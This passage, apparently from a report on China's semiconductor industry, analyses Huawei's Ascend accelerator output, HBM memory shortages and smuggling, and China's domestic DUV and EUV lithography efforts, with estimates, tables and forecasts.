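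| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | Double the median case |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Model of each source of memory |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting dies as finished accelerators. Bloomberg's sources also mentioned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, which would make 800,000 accelerators with two dies each.

The Commerce Department may also have left out accelerators built with TSMC's dies, which would explain much of the gap between its estimate and the two estimates of about 800,000. McGuire thinks the government probably had good reasons for its number. But if the 1,000 or more linked systems that Huawei had shipped by September 2026 are all full CloudMatrix 384s, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs, so 200,000 looks too low for everything Huawei shipped in 2025.

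Estimates for 2026 differ mainly over memory. Patel and colleagues expected China's supply of foreign memory to run out around the end of 2025 and calculated that Chinese memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's figure for accelerators with advanced Chinese memory is similar, at 240,000. Its total of 1.5 million also includes accelerators that use smuggled memory or foreign memory left over from earlier years, and 750,000 that use a slower kind. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, give almost the same range for 2026.

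Several sources of these estimates have a stake in the numbers. The Commerce Department runs the export controls and benefits when they appear to work. McGuire told ChinaTalk that American chip companies have the opposite incentive, because Washington has been more willing to let them sell a chip in China if Chinese companies already make one nearly as good. McGuire argues for keeping the controls. But his high case for 2025, which he presented as double the highest public estimates, matches what Epoch AI now considers most likely.

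### Why memory is the tighter limit

Advanced accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic dies. Thousands of very short wires connect the two, so data moves much faster than from ordinary memory elsewhere on a circuit board. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States lead the HBM market.

The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Chinese companies had expected the rule and bought heavily. Patel and colleagues estimate that they acquired 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and the deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

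Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 shows how Huawei is stretching its supply. The last column gives each group's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total theoretical speed.

| Accelerator | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 350,000 |
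| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Nearly 45% of Huawei's new computing power in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory.

Half of the units don't use HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, already produces LPDDR in volume, and Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT's version in some of Huawei's Mate 80 phones. This memory gives the 950PR less bandwidth, 1.6 terabytes per second compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read, and saves its HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answer.

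CXMT is trying to fill the gap. It used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that the company has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's H200. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that its yields were only 20% to 30%. High yields are hard to reach because one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers has an 85% chance of working, only 27% of the stacks will work (0.85⁸).

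In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) still found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume in late November. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore prove too high.

Smugglers supply part of the difference. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a route around the US rule, which bans exports of HBM on its own but restricts finished packages according to their processors. One smuggler designs processors too weak to be useful in data centres. Packaging companies outside mainland China attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors and the packages go to Hong Kong. Couriers carry the packages into the mainland, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp during removal. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment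 volumes, and Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules.

Prices are consistent with a severe memory shortage. A Shenzhen broker said one unit of HBM3E costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei has reportedly told some customers to find their own memory for the upcoming 960DT. It also raised the 950DT's price by 20–50% within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The 950DT has four memory stacks, which would cost about $16,000 at the broker's price. At the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed for the 950DT, the chip matched Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. The new price nearly halves the 950DT's bandwidth per dollar.

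By comparison, SMIC has wafers to spare. At a yield of 30% and a packaging yield of 80%, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need about 5,200 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's expected capacity in 2026. Even at a 10% yield, they would need only about a quarter of that capacity. The margin could be smaller, because SMIC may have far less capacity for N+3 than for all its 7 nm-class processes. Patel and colleagues calculate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They also note that during trade talks China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

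Lithography will matter more as China's memory supply grows. Epoch AI compares what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM with what Nvidia makes:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's total advantage in computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

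Nvidia gains in the second row partly because TSMC's finer processes fit more arithmetic into each package. Huawei could also pair each gigabyte of memory with more logic, but that would take more silicon, and SMIC's wafer output could then become the limit. CNAS argues for tighter scanner controls on the grounds that China could narrow the computing gap by producing weaker chips in large numbers. That is a reasonable concern for the late 2020s, but more scanners would have added few accelerators in 2026.

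### Other factories and other customers

According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips as of September 2025, but Huawei was building its own factories. They say Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei's equipment company, SiCarrier, is trying to copy foreign machines.

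Patel and colleagues cite reports that the combined production of these factories could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Tom's Hardware also describes new plants that could overtake SMIC's comparable lines once fully operational. Equipment alone doesn't guarantee good yields, and SMIC needed years to improve its own process. Huawei works closely with SMIC on yields and new processes, which should help it transfer N+2 or N+3 to other sites. So far, the known chips made on either process come from SMIC.

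Huawei also has to share SMIC with other designers. Cambricon, which sells to companies such as ByteDance, aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026. It depends on SMIC for wafers and faces the same memory shortage, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are increasing production of their own designs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips, and expects the company to receive 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028.

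### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators. Nvidia makes about four times as many accelerators, and each is on average 6.6 times as powerful, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is 6%. If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production, all Chinese designers together produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Their share of the world's output is smaller because Google, AMD and others also make accelerators.

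Other estimates are close to this, despite the disagreement over units. McGuire puts Huawei's computing power in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's in his high case and less than 3% in his median case. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at 1–2%, according to the Hudson Institute. All of these estimates use theoretical speeds, which overstate Huawei's position because its software uses the hardware less efficiently than Nvidia's does.

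Catching up through volume alone looks unrealistic. McGuire told ChinaTalk that matching Nvidia in 2027 would take about 200 million Huawei accelerators, which would require 11 million wafers even at the generous yields he assumed. SMIC's expected capacity that year is less than 1 million wafers. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, at a cost of over $40 billion.

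China has many more accelerators than its production suggests. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that China would have 4.6 million accelerators by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. Huawei shipped about 1.3 million in 2024 and 2025, so most of the Chinese total must have come from other suppliers or earlier years.

### Training large models

China could train a large model despite a shortage of accelerators if one developer received a big share of the supply. For CSIS, the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough computing power for at least one leading developer. In December 2025, McGuire described xAI's Colossus, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, as the largest AI data centre in operation. The H200 is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic, so on paper Huawei's 2026 output could supply three such centres.

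Huawei has spread its accelerators widely. It supplied about 1,000 linked systems to more than 370 customers, an average of fewer than three each, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The computing power used to train the leading models is also growing fast. McGuire reports that it has increased about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, while Huawei's unit output will less than double in 2026.

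Chinese models nevertheless trail the best American ones by months, while Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years. The gap in models is smaller partly because leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips. They bought many of these legally before US rules tightened, and they can still legally rent American chips through cloud services. Smuggling adds more, though RAND says even the highest estimates usually involved tens of thousands of accelerators, far fewer than could be made with the dies from TSMC.

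The small gap between models is therefore weak evidence that Chinese factories can support leading AI development, or that computing power doesn't matter. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint. McGuire estimated that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero.

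### Serving users

The shortage is harder to avoid when companies run finished models for the public, because more users require more computing power. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia alone would take half of the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Straits Times reports that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, though it is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

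Chinese companies can respond to the chip shortage by using smaller models, making their software more efficient or processing many requests together. Processing requests together serves more people per chip but can make each one wait longer. Chinese companies have also invested less in AI data centres. McGuire calculated in late 2025 that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much as their Chinese competitors, and he attributed the difference mainly to China's lack of chips. Weaker demand or tighter finances could also explain some of it.

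### Military use

Military systems may need far fewer accelerators. One per cent of Huawei's output in 2026 is 15,000, enough for 39 CloudMatrix 384 systems. That would be very little for a public chatbot but a lot for analysing satellite images or running simulations. The Chinese government could also give its armed forces first claim on the supply, so a shortage that raises prices for DeepSeek would hardly affect them.

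American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues against selling advanced chips to China, says exports can help the Chinese military both by giving it computing power directly and by strengthening the AI laboratories whose models it can use. Export controls can do little about the military's direct supply, because Chinese factories already make enough accelerators for many military projects. They have more effect on the laboratories. If military advantage comes to depend on having the most capable models, or on running millions of copies of them for tasks such as cyberattacks, China's armed forces will face the same shortage of computing power as its companies.

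## China's first home-built immersion scanners

China's advanced chips all depend on immersion scanners from ASML, so a Chinese immersion scanner would be valuable even if it were slower and less accurate. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing one. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, with the first machines going to the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times then identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

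The evidence is thin, since The Information relied on two unnamed people and Reuters on one. Aishengna has no website and has announced nothing. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* advises caution about claims of Chinese chipmaking breakthroughs in general, because local governments and companies win recognition and funding by exaggerating them. A secretive company is less likely to have that motive, but its secrecy also leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

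Accounts differ on how far along the machines are. The Reuters source expected them to need more testing, and The Information's sources expected deliveries later in 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five.

### Where the machine came from

Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and two state-owned shareholders. According to the Reuters source, it took in engineering teams from the older companies Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng.

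SMEE began in 2002 as part of a state programme to build a dry 193 nm scanner. Its simplest machines are the only ones it has sold steadily, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They use 365 nm (i-line) light, mostly for packaging finished chips. Raaijmakers writes in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* (2026) that trusted industry sources rate them at least as reliable as machines from Veeco, the market leader. AMIES, which took over this business, claims to have 500 machines installed.

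SMEE has had much less success with machines for printing the chips themselves. It earned about $50 million from a 248 nm model in the early 2010s, then dropped it for lack of interest. It built a prototype dry 193 nm scanner in 2011. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes that model as in mass production by May 2025, but the AI Futures Project finds no commercial sales. In December 2023, an SMEE shareholder posted an announcement of a 28 nm immersion machine, then promptly deleted the post.

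In April 2026, Bits&Chips relayed a Korean newspaper report that SMEE was advertising a "10nm-capable" immersion scanner as already in mass production, without giving specifications. In November, DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that SMEE claimed to source more than 90% of the key components in its new front-end systems within China. But the new platform SMEE exhibited that month is for dry machines using 365 and 248 nm light, according to DoNews' *SMEE新一代前道干式光刻机平台亮相进博会* (2026), so the claim is little evidence of local sourcing in immersion scanners.

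Yuliangsheng was founded in 2022 and is an affiliate of SiCarrier, an equipment company linked to Huawei. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner and aimed to use it in production from 2027. The newspaper compared the scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008 or 2009. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai, so Aishengna's scanner was probably developed from the one SMIC tested.

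### What a "28 nm" scanner can print

Reports usually call Aishengna's product a 28 nm scanner, meaning it can print each layer of a 28 nm-generation chip in one exposure. It can't print lines 28 nm wide in one exposure, since even a perfect lens with water would have a limit of about 34 nm (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.44).

Aishengna hasn't disclosed the scanner's resolution, but its 28 nm label allows a rough estimate. The finest wires in TSMC's 28 nm process have a pitch of about 90 nm, so the scanner needs a resolution of 45 nm or better. That requires a numerical aperture of about 1.14 (0.266 × 193 ÷ 45) if its k₁ matches that of ASML's immersion scanners, which have a numerical aperture of 1.35. A lens noticeably worse than ASML's could therefore be good enough for a 28 nm scanner.

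A resolution of 45 nm would also be enough for the 40 nm pitch of 7 nm-class chips with quadruple patterning, while a resolution of 40 nm would require only double patterning. Sources cited by TrendForce said the Yuliangsheng machine could in theory even help make 5 nm chips, though with much lower yields.

Overlay is the bigger obstacle, and Aishengna hasn't published a figure for it either. As a rule of thumb, a process label can be about three times the scanner's overlay, so an overlay of 9 nm would be good enough for 28 nm chips. The 7 nm generation needs 3.6 nm. A scanner could therefore work well in a 28 nm factory but be unusable for the critical layers of a 7 nm chip.

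Aishengna hasn't disclosed throughput either, and no factory has published its yield with the machine. Speed and accuracy are hard to achieve together in an immersion scanner because the wafer moves under a small pool of water. Raaijmakers explains that fast movement creates bubbles, which spoil the image, and leaves droplets on the wafer, which disturb the alignment. The first wafers from ASML's immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects. ASML needed years to eliminate them, partly by surrounding the water with a curtain of carbon dioxide gas. Chinese engineers can study such solutions in ASML's patents, but they still have to make their own version work.

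Raaijmakers thinks a working Chinese machine probably processes only a handful of wafers per hour. He bases this on SMEE's record and the difficulty of the task, not on a measurement. He also thinks it unlikely that an unknown company could suddenly produce a factory-ready immersion scanner. Aishengna's reported engineers are less of an unknown because they had worked on lithography at SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

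### How many scanners a 7 nm-class line needs

The number of scanners a factory needs depends on how often each wafer has to pass through one:

scanners = wafers per month × exposures per wafer ÷ (wafers exposed per hour × hours per month)

SMIC's expected capacity for 7 nm-class chips in 2026 is 60,000 wafers a month. With Patel and colleagues' figures of 60 exposures per wafer and 165 wafers per hour (60% of the NXT:1980Di's advertised speed), and 730 hours in a month, the calculation is:

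60,000 × 60 ÷ (165 × 730) ≈ 30 scanners

A slower machine raises the number in proportion. Raaijmakers considers about 100 wafers per hour the minimum for a commercially viable scanner. The table uses the same 60% for 100 wafers per hour and for 10, which is a generous reading of his "handful". The last column shows the output from the 25 machines that Aishengna plans to build by the end of 2027.

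| Advertised or assumed top speed (wafers per hour) | Exposures per scanner per month | Scanners needed for 60,000 wafers a month | Wafers a month from 25 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 (NXT:1980Di) | 120,000 | 30 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 44,000 | 82 | 18,000 |
| 10 | 4,400 | 820 | 1,800 |

If a 7 nm process needs 34 exposures per wafer, the low end of the estimates, every scanner count in the table would fall by 43%. The table also assumes that the Chinese machines' overlay is good enough for every layer and that all 25 go to 7 nm-class production. Both assumptions are too favourable, since the first units are for testing and Aishengna will divide them among at least three customers.

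Home-built scanners could more realistically support SMIC's planned growth than its whole capacity. Going from 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a month in 2027 would take 10 more scanners as fast as the NXT:1980Di, or 27 with a top speed of 100 wafers per hour. At the lower speed, Aishengna's 20 machines for that year would not be enough, even if SMIC got all of them.

The planned output is also small compared with ASML's. Five machines are about 4% of the roughly 130 immersion scanners ASML ships in a year, and 20 are about 15%. China alone bought roughly 90 from ASML in 2024. Chinese factories already have several hundred DUV machines of all types, and *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) projects that these will print millions of advanced logic dies in 2026. For the next few years, China's output of AI accelerators will depend far more on keeping those machines running than on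 Aishengna's deliveries.

### The parts China still imports

Most of the new scanner's parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). Delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production this year. The reports don't identify the Japanese parts, but Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) cites lasers and precision optics as areas where Chinese substitutes are weak. The laser maker Beijing RSLaser has a 193 nm prototype that fires 4,000 pulses per second, compared with about 6,000 for the lasers in ASML's immersion scanners. The company intends it for 65 and 90 nm-class machines.

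To use a scanner, a factory also needs a track, a machine that coats each wafer with photoresist before the exposure, then bakes and develops it afterwards. Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022. The Chinese supplier Kingsemi has reached the 28 nm class and is working on 14 nm. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist used in immersion scanners. The chairman of one of them, Xuzhou B&C, thinks mass production of China's most important advanced resists is five years away.

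If Japan stopped exporting these products, Chinese factories might be unable to print chips even with a home-built scanner. The new machine therefore reduces China's dependence on ASML more than its dependence on foreign suppliers as a whole.

### Why lithography trails etching and deposition

Chinese equipment makers have done much better outside lithography. Tom's Hardware gives figures from China's semiconductor industry association for their share of Chinese factories' purchases in 2025:

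| Equipment | Chinese suppliers' share |
|---|---|
| Etching | over 40% |
| Thin-film deposition | over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |
| All equipment | 35% |

The overall share was only about 10% three years earlier. Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, rose from eighth among the world's chip equipment companies in 2022 to fifth in 2025, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026).

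Even 18% probably overstates Chinese suppliers' share of lithography spending in China. ASML sold China about €8 billion of systems in 2025. If Chinese suppliers had 18% of spending, their sales would have been at least €1.8 billion, or about $2.1 billion. SMEE won a government contract in December 2025 for a 248 nm scanner at about $16 million, and Chinese suppliers would have to sell some 130 machines at that price in one year to reach $2.1 billion. The association may be counting machines instead of spending, which would give a cheap packaging tool as much weight as a scanner. Tom's Hardware notes that most of the Chinese share is in packaging and older generations of chips.

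One reason for the difference is that a new scanner has to align its layer with those that the factory's other scanners have printed, while an etching machine can take over a single step if it cuts that layer well enough. Lithography also depends on a few specialised suppliers of lasers and lenses.

Multiple patterning relies heavily on deposition and etching, so China's strength in tools for these steps makes an older scanner more useful. However, the shares in the table cover factories of every generation and don't show how many of these tools can handle the steps in a 7 nm process.

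### A market that export controls created

Before the export controls, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk their production on domestic scanners. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMEE therefore lacked the experience it needed, because toolmakers find and fix most faults by working with factories that process real wafers. The AI Futures Project argues that export controls and government pressure can change this by giving factories a reason to accept inferior machines.

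The memory maker YMTC is already replacing other kinds of foreign equipment. Roughly half of its tools came from American suppliers before US restrictions hit it in 2022, and it is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have also had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on wafer-processing equipment to reach $53 billion in 2027. Aishengna's 20 machines would account for only about 3% of that if they were priced like ASML's immersion scanners, at nearly $90 million each.

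Export controls can't be the whole explanation, since the state founded SMEE to build DUV scanners long before the controls existed. The controls have also only partly protected this market, because Chinese factories can still buy ASML's older immersion scanners. Fear of losing access to those scanners or their maintenance may give SMIC a stronger motive to test Aishengna's machines than the current rules do.

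### How long reliable production could take

Nikon's experience suggests that a working scanner is not enough to persuade advanced factories to buy it. Nikon has made DUV machines since 1988, and Raaijmakers considers its immersion scanners at least as capable as ASML's, and cheaper. Yet Nikon sold only 11 of them in its 2024 fiscal year and none in the first three quarters of the next. He attributes this to the years of calibration and software work needed to match a new scanner's overlay to that of a factory's existing ASML machines. Aishengna faces the same problem, because Chinese factories also have large ASML fleets. But its customers may lose the option of buying from ASML, which Nikon's customers always had.

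Forecasts for the Chinese machines range from the late 2020s to the late 2030s. The AI Futures Project expects domestic immersion scanners to enter large-scale 7 nm production between 2032 and 2038, with 2035 as its median. It measured how long earlier stages of development took elsewhere and added the same interval to a comparable date in China:

| Interval outside China | Length | Starting point in China | Result |
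|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon's first DUV machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 years | SMEE's founding (2002) | 2032 |
| ASML's first 248 nm machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 years | SMEE's first 248 nm machine (2011) | 2038 |
| ASML's scanners of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2033 |
| ASML's scanners of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2036 |

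This method probably overestimates the wait. In 2007 no chipmaker was ready to make 7 nm chips, so for part of ASML's eleven years its customers didn't yet need such a machine. SMIC needs one now and already knows how to make 7 nm-class chips on ASML's scanners. Aishengna can also study ASML's patents and the ASML machines in Chinese factories. But ASML had suppliers with far more experience, and one company's history is a weak basis for any forecast.

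Analysts at the bank UBS expect Chinese immersion scanners to be used for high-volume manufacturing in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. They compared patents on lasers and light sources and put China about where ASML was in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion machine. Their forecast doesn't specify 7 nm chips, so it and the AI Futures Project's forecast could both be right if Chinese scanners are used to make 28 nm chips for several years before 7 nm chips.

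Scanners that are only good enough for 28 nm could still help China increase its output of advanced chips. A company that makes both 28 nm and 7 nm chips could move its 28 nm work to the Chinese scanners and use its ASML machines for 7 nm. At a top speed of 100 wafers per hour each, 20 Chinese scanners could replace about seven of ASML's NXT:1980Di machines, which would be enough to make nearly 15,000 more 7 nm-class wafers a month.

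## The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China has built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that engineers finished the machine in early 2025. By December, it was generating EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants it to produce its first working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Volume production would come later.

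The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's scanner is about the size of a school bus. The prototype's builders tried to match ASML's dimensions and failed, then made the machine many times larger to get more power.

### The people and the parts

The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the participating companies and state institutes. Tom's Hardware reports that the project involves more than 3,000 researchers and that SMEE, the older Chinese scanner maker, is responsible for joining the parts into a complete system.

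A team of former ASML engineers, including recently retired, Chinese-born ones, built the prototype. Reuters reports that some work under false names, even among former colleagues who recognise them. Its sources thought copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. China has offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit, Lin Nan, used to head light-source technology at ASML.

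Many parts are second-hand. The project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble pieces of EUV and DUV machines while cameras film their desks, and they earn a bonus for each component they put back together.

Salvaged parts are useful for learning how a machine works, but they can't support series production. To build more machines, China needs suppliers that can make each part repeatedly to the same standard.

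### What has happened since

No public report shows that the prototype has made a chip. In July 2026, Reuters still described it as years from production. Tom's Hardware wrote in August that it had not yet exposed a wafer. That claim goes further than the original investigation, whose sources said only that the prototype had not made working chips. It may have printed test patterns, which a scanner can do long before it can help make a chip.

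Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, told foreign journalists in September that China was developing EUV equipment but still relied on DUV, according to IT之家. His statement contradicts a rumour, relayed by TrendForce in March 2025, that Huawei would start trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026.

### Making enough light

None of the published Chinese figures come from the Shenzhen machine, but several groups have described light sources of their own:

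| Source | Method | EUV power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's scanner of 2010 | Laser-produced plasma | 1 |
| Langdao Silex prototype (2026) | Laser-produced plasma | over 15 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Electric discharge, assisted by a laser | about 100 |
| ASML's production scanners | Laser-produced plasma | about 600 |
| ASML's demonstration source | Laser-produced plasma | 1,000 |

The 1-watt figure comes from ASML, and the Harbin and 600-watt figures come from Tom's Hardware. Langdao Silex is a startup with roots at Tsinghua University. *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that 90% of the components in the startup's light source are Chinese and that the company expects commercialisation to take another three to five years.

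A scanner needs so much power because very little of the light reaches the wafer. The NXE:3800E, ASML's best standard EUV scanner, delivers 30 millijoules to each square centimetre. A wafer has about 80 fields of 8.58 cm², so exposing it takes about 21 joules (80 × 8.58 × 0.030). At 220 wafers per hour, that averages only 1.3 watts. The mirrors and the mask absorb most of the rest, and some light is wasted while the wafer moves between fields.

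If a Chinese scanner matched the NXE:3800E in everything except the power of its light source, its output would fall roughly in proportion to that power. It would process about 37 wafers per hour with a 100-watt source and five or six with a 15-watt source. The actual numbers would be somewhat higher, because moving and measuring a wafer takes the same time at any power.

The Harbin source vaporises tin with a small laser, then heats the vapour into plasma with a strong electric current between two electrodes, so it does not need the huge carbon dioxide laser that ASML uses. Because the electrodes sit close to the plasma, they wear out and add debris. Only one EUV scanner has shipped with this kind of source, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011, according to TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*. TechInsights rated the Chinese version at a twentieth of Western power, while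 100 watts would be a sixth of ASML's 600. The source may have improved since, or the two figures may refer to power at different points in the machine. ASML counts only the light that passes through the opening into the scanner, which is always less than the plasma gives off.

### Conversion efficiency

Lin's group in Shanghai has published an efficiency instead of a power. Conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light:

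conversion efficiency = EUV energy within a 2% band around 13.5 nm ÷ laser energy

Light outside this narrow band is useless because the scanner's mirrors hardly reflect it. In *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics*, Hu, He and colleagues (2025) fired a 1-micrometre solid-state laser at solid tin and converted 3.42% of the laser light into EUV light. Tom's Hardware gives about 5.5% as the commercial requirement. To produce 600 watts of EUV light, a source would need about 11 kilowatts of laser light at 5.5% and 17.5 kilowatts at 3.42%, before counting any EUV light lost on the way to the scanner.

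Hu and colleagues found the best efficiency at a laser intensity of 82 billion watts per square centimetre. Efficiency was five times lower at an eighth of that intensity, and it also fell at higher intensities. Even at the best setting, only 7% of the EUV light they measured was in the usable band. A 1-micrometre laser makes a dense plasma, which reabsorbs part of its own light.

The group accepts this disadvantage because solid-state lasers are compact and waste less electricity. They turn roughly 10–15% of their electricity into laser light, compared with about 3% for carbon dioxide lasers. Multiplying these figures by the share of laser light converted to EUV gives an overall efficiency of 0.34–0.51% for the Chinese method and about 0.17% for a carbon dioxide laser with 5.5% conversion. The Chinese method could therefore use less electricity if it worked at full scale.

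It is still far from full scale. ASML's latest sources hit 60,000 moving droplets per second, each containing only a tiny amount of tin. A laser striking a solid block throws off much more debris, and a good result from single pulses doesn't show that the laser can run at high power for months. Lin now works at Beihang University, and the publications listed on his page there include a 2023 paper on a stream of 100,000 tin droplets per second and 2026 papers on 2-micrometre lasers. The longer wavelength produces a thinner plasma that absorbs less of its own light.

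Tsinghua University has also proposed making EUV light with a particle accelerator, but that would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around. Tom's Hardware describes the proposal as still an academic project.

### The rest of the machine

The prototype's main weakness is its mirrors, according to Reuters' sources, because the project has struggled to get optics like those made by ASML's partner Zeiss. A research institute in Changchun fed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational in early 2025, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

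The effects of small mirror flaws compound because the light reflects off many mirrors in turn. If each of ten mirrors reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, the wafer would receive less than half as much ((0.65 ÷ 0.70)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). Roughness also scatters light into parts of the pattern that should stay dark. China also has a problem with optics for DUV machines, which are easier to build. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that the Huawei-backed immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

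Contamination gradually degrades the mirrors. Tin from the plasma settles on the collector mirror, so a source that is bright on its first day can be too dim a week later. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China will have made "meaningful progress" once its source is powerful and reliable enough and doesn't cause too much contamination.

Overlay depends largely on the stages, which move the mask and wafer. Stoeldraijer (2009), in a presentation for ASML, reported an overlay of under 7 nm for the company's first EUV prototype. The NXE:3800E achieves 0.9 nm. China has published no figure for the Shenzhen machine.

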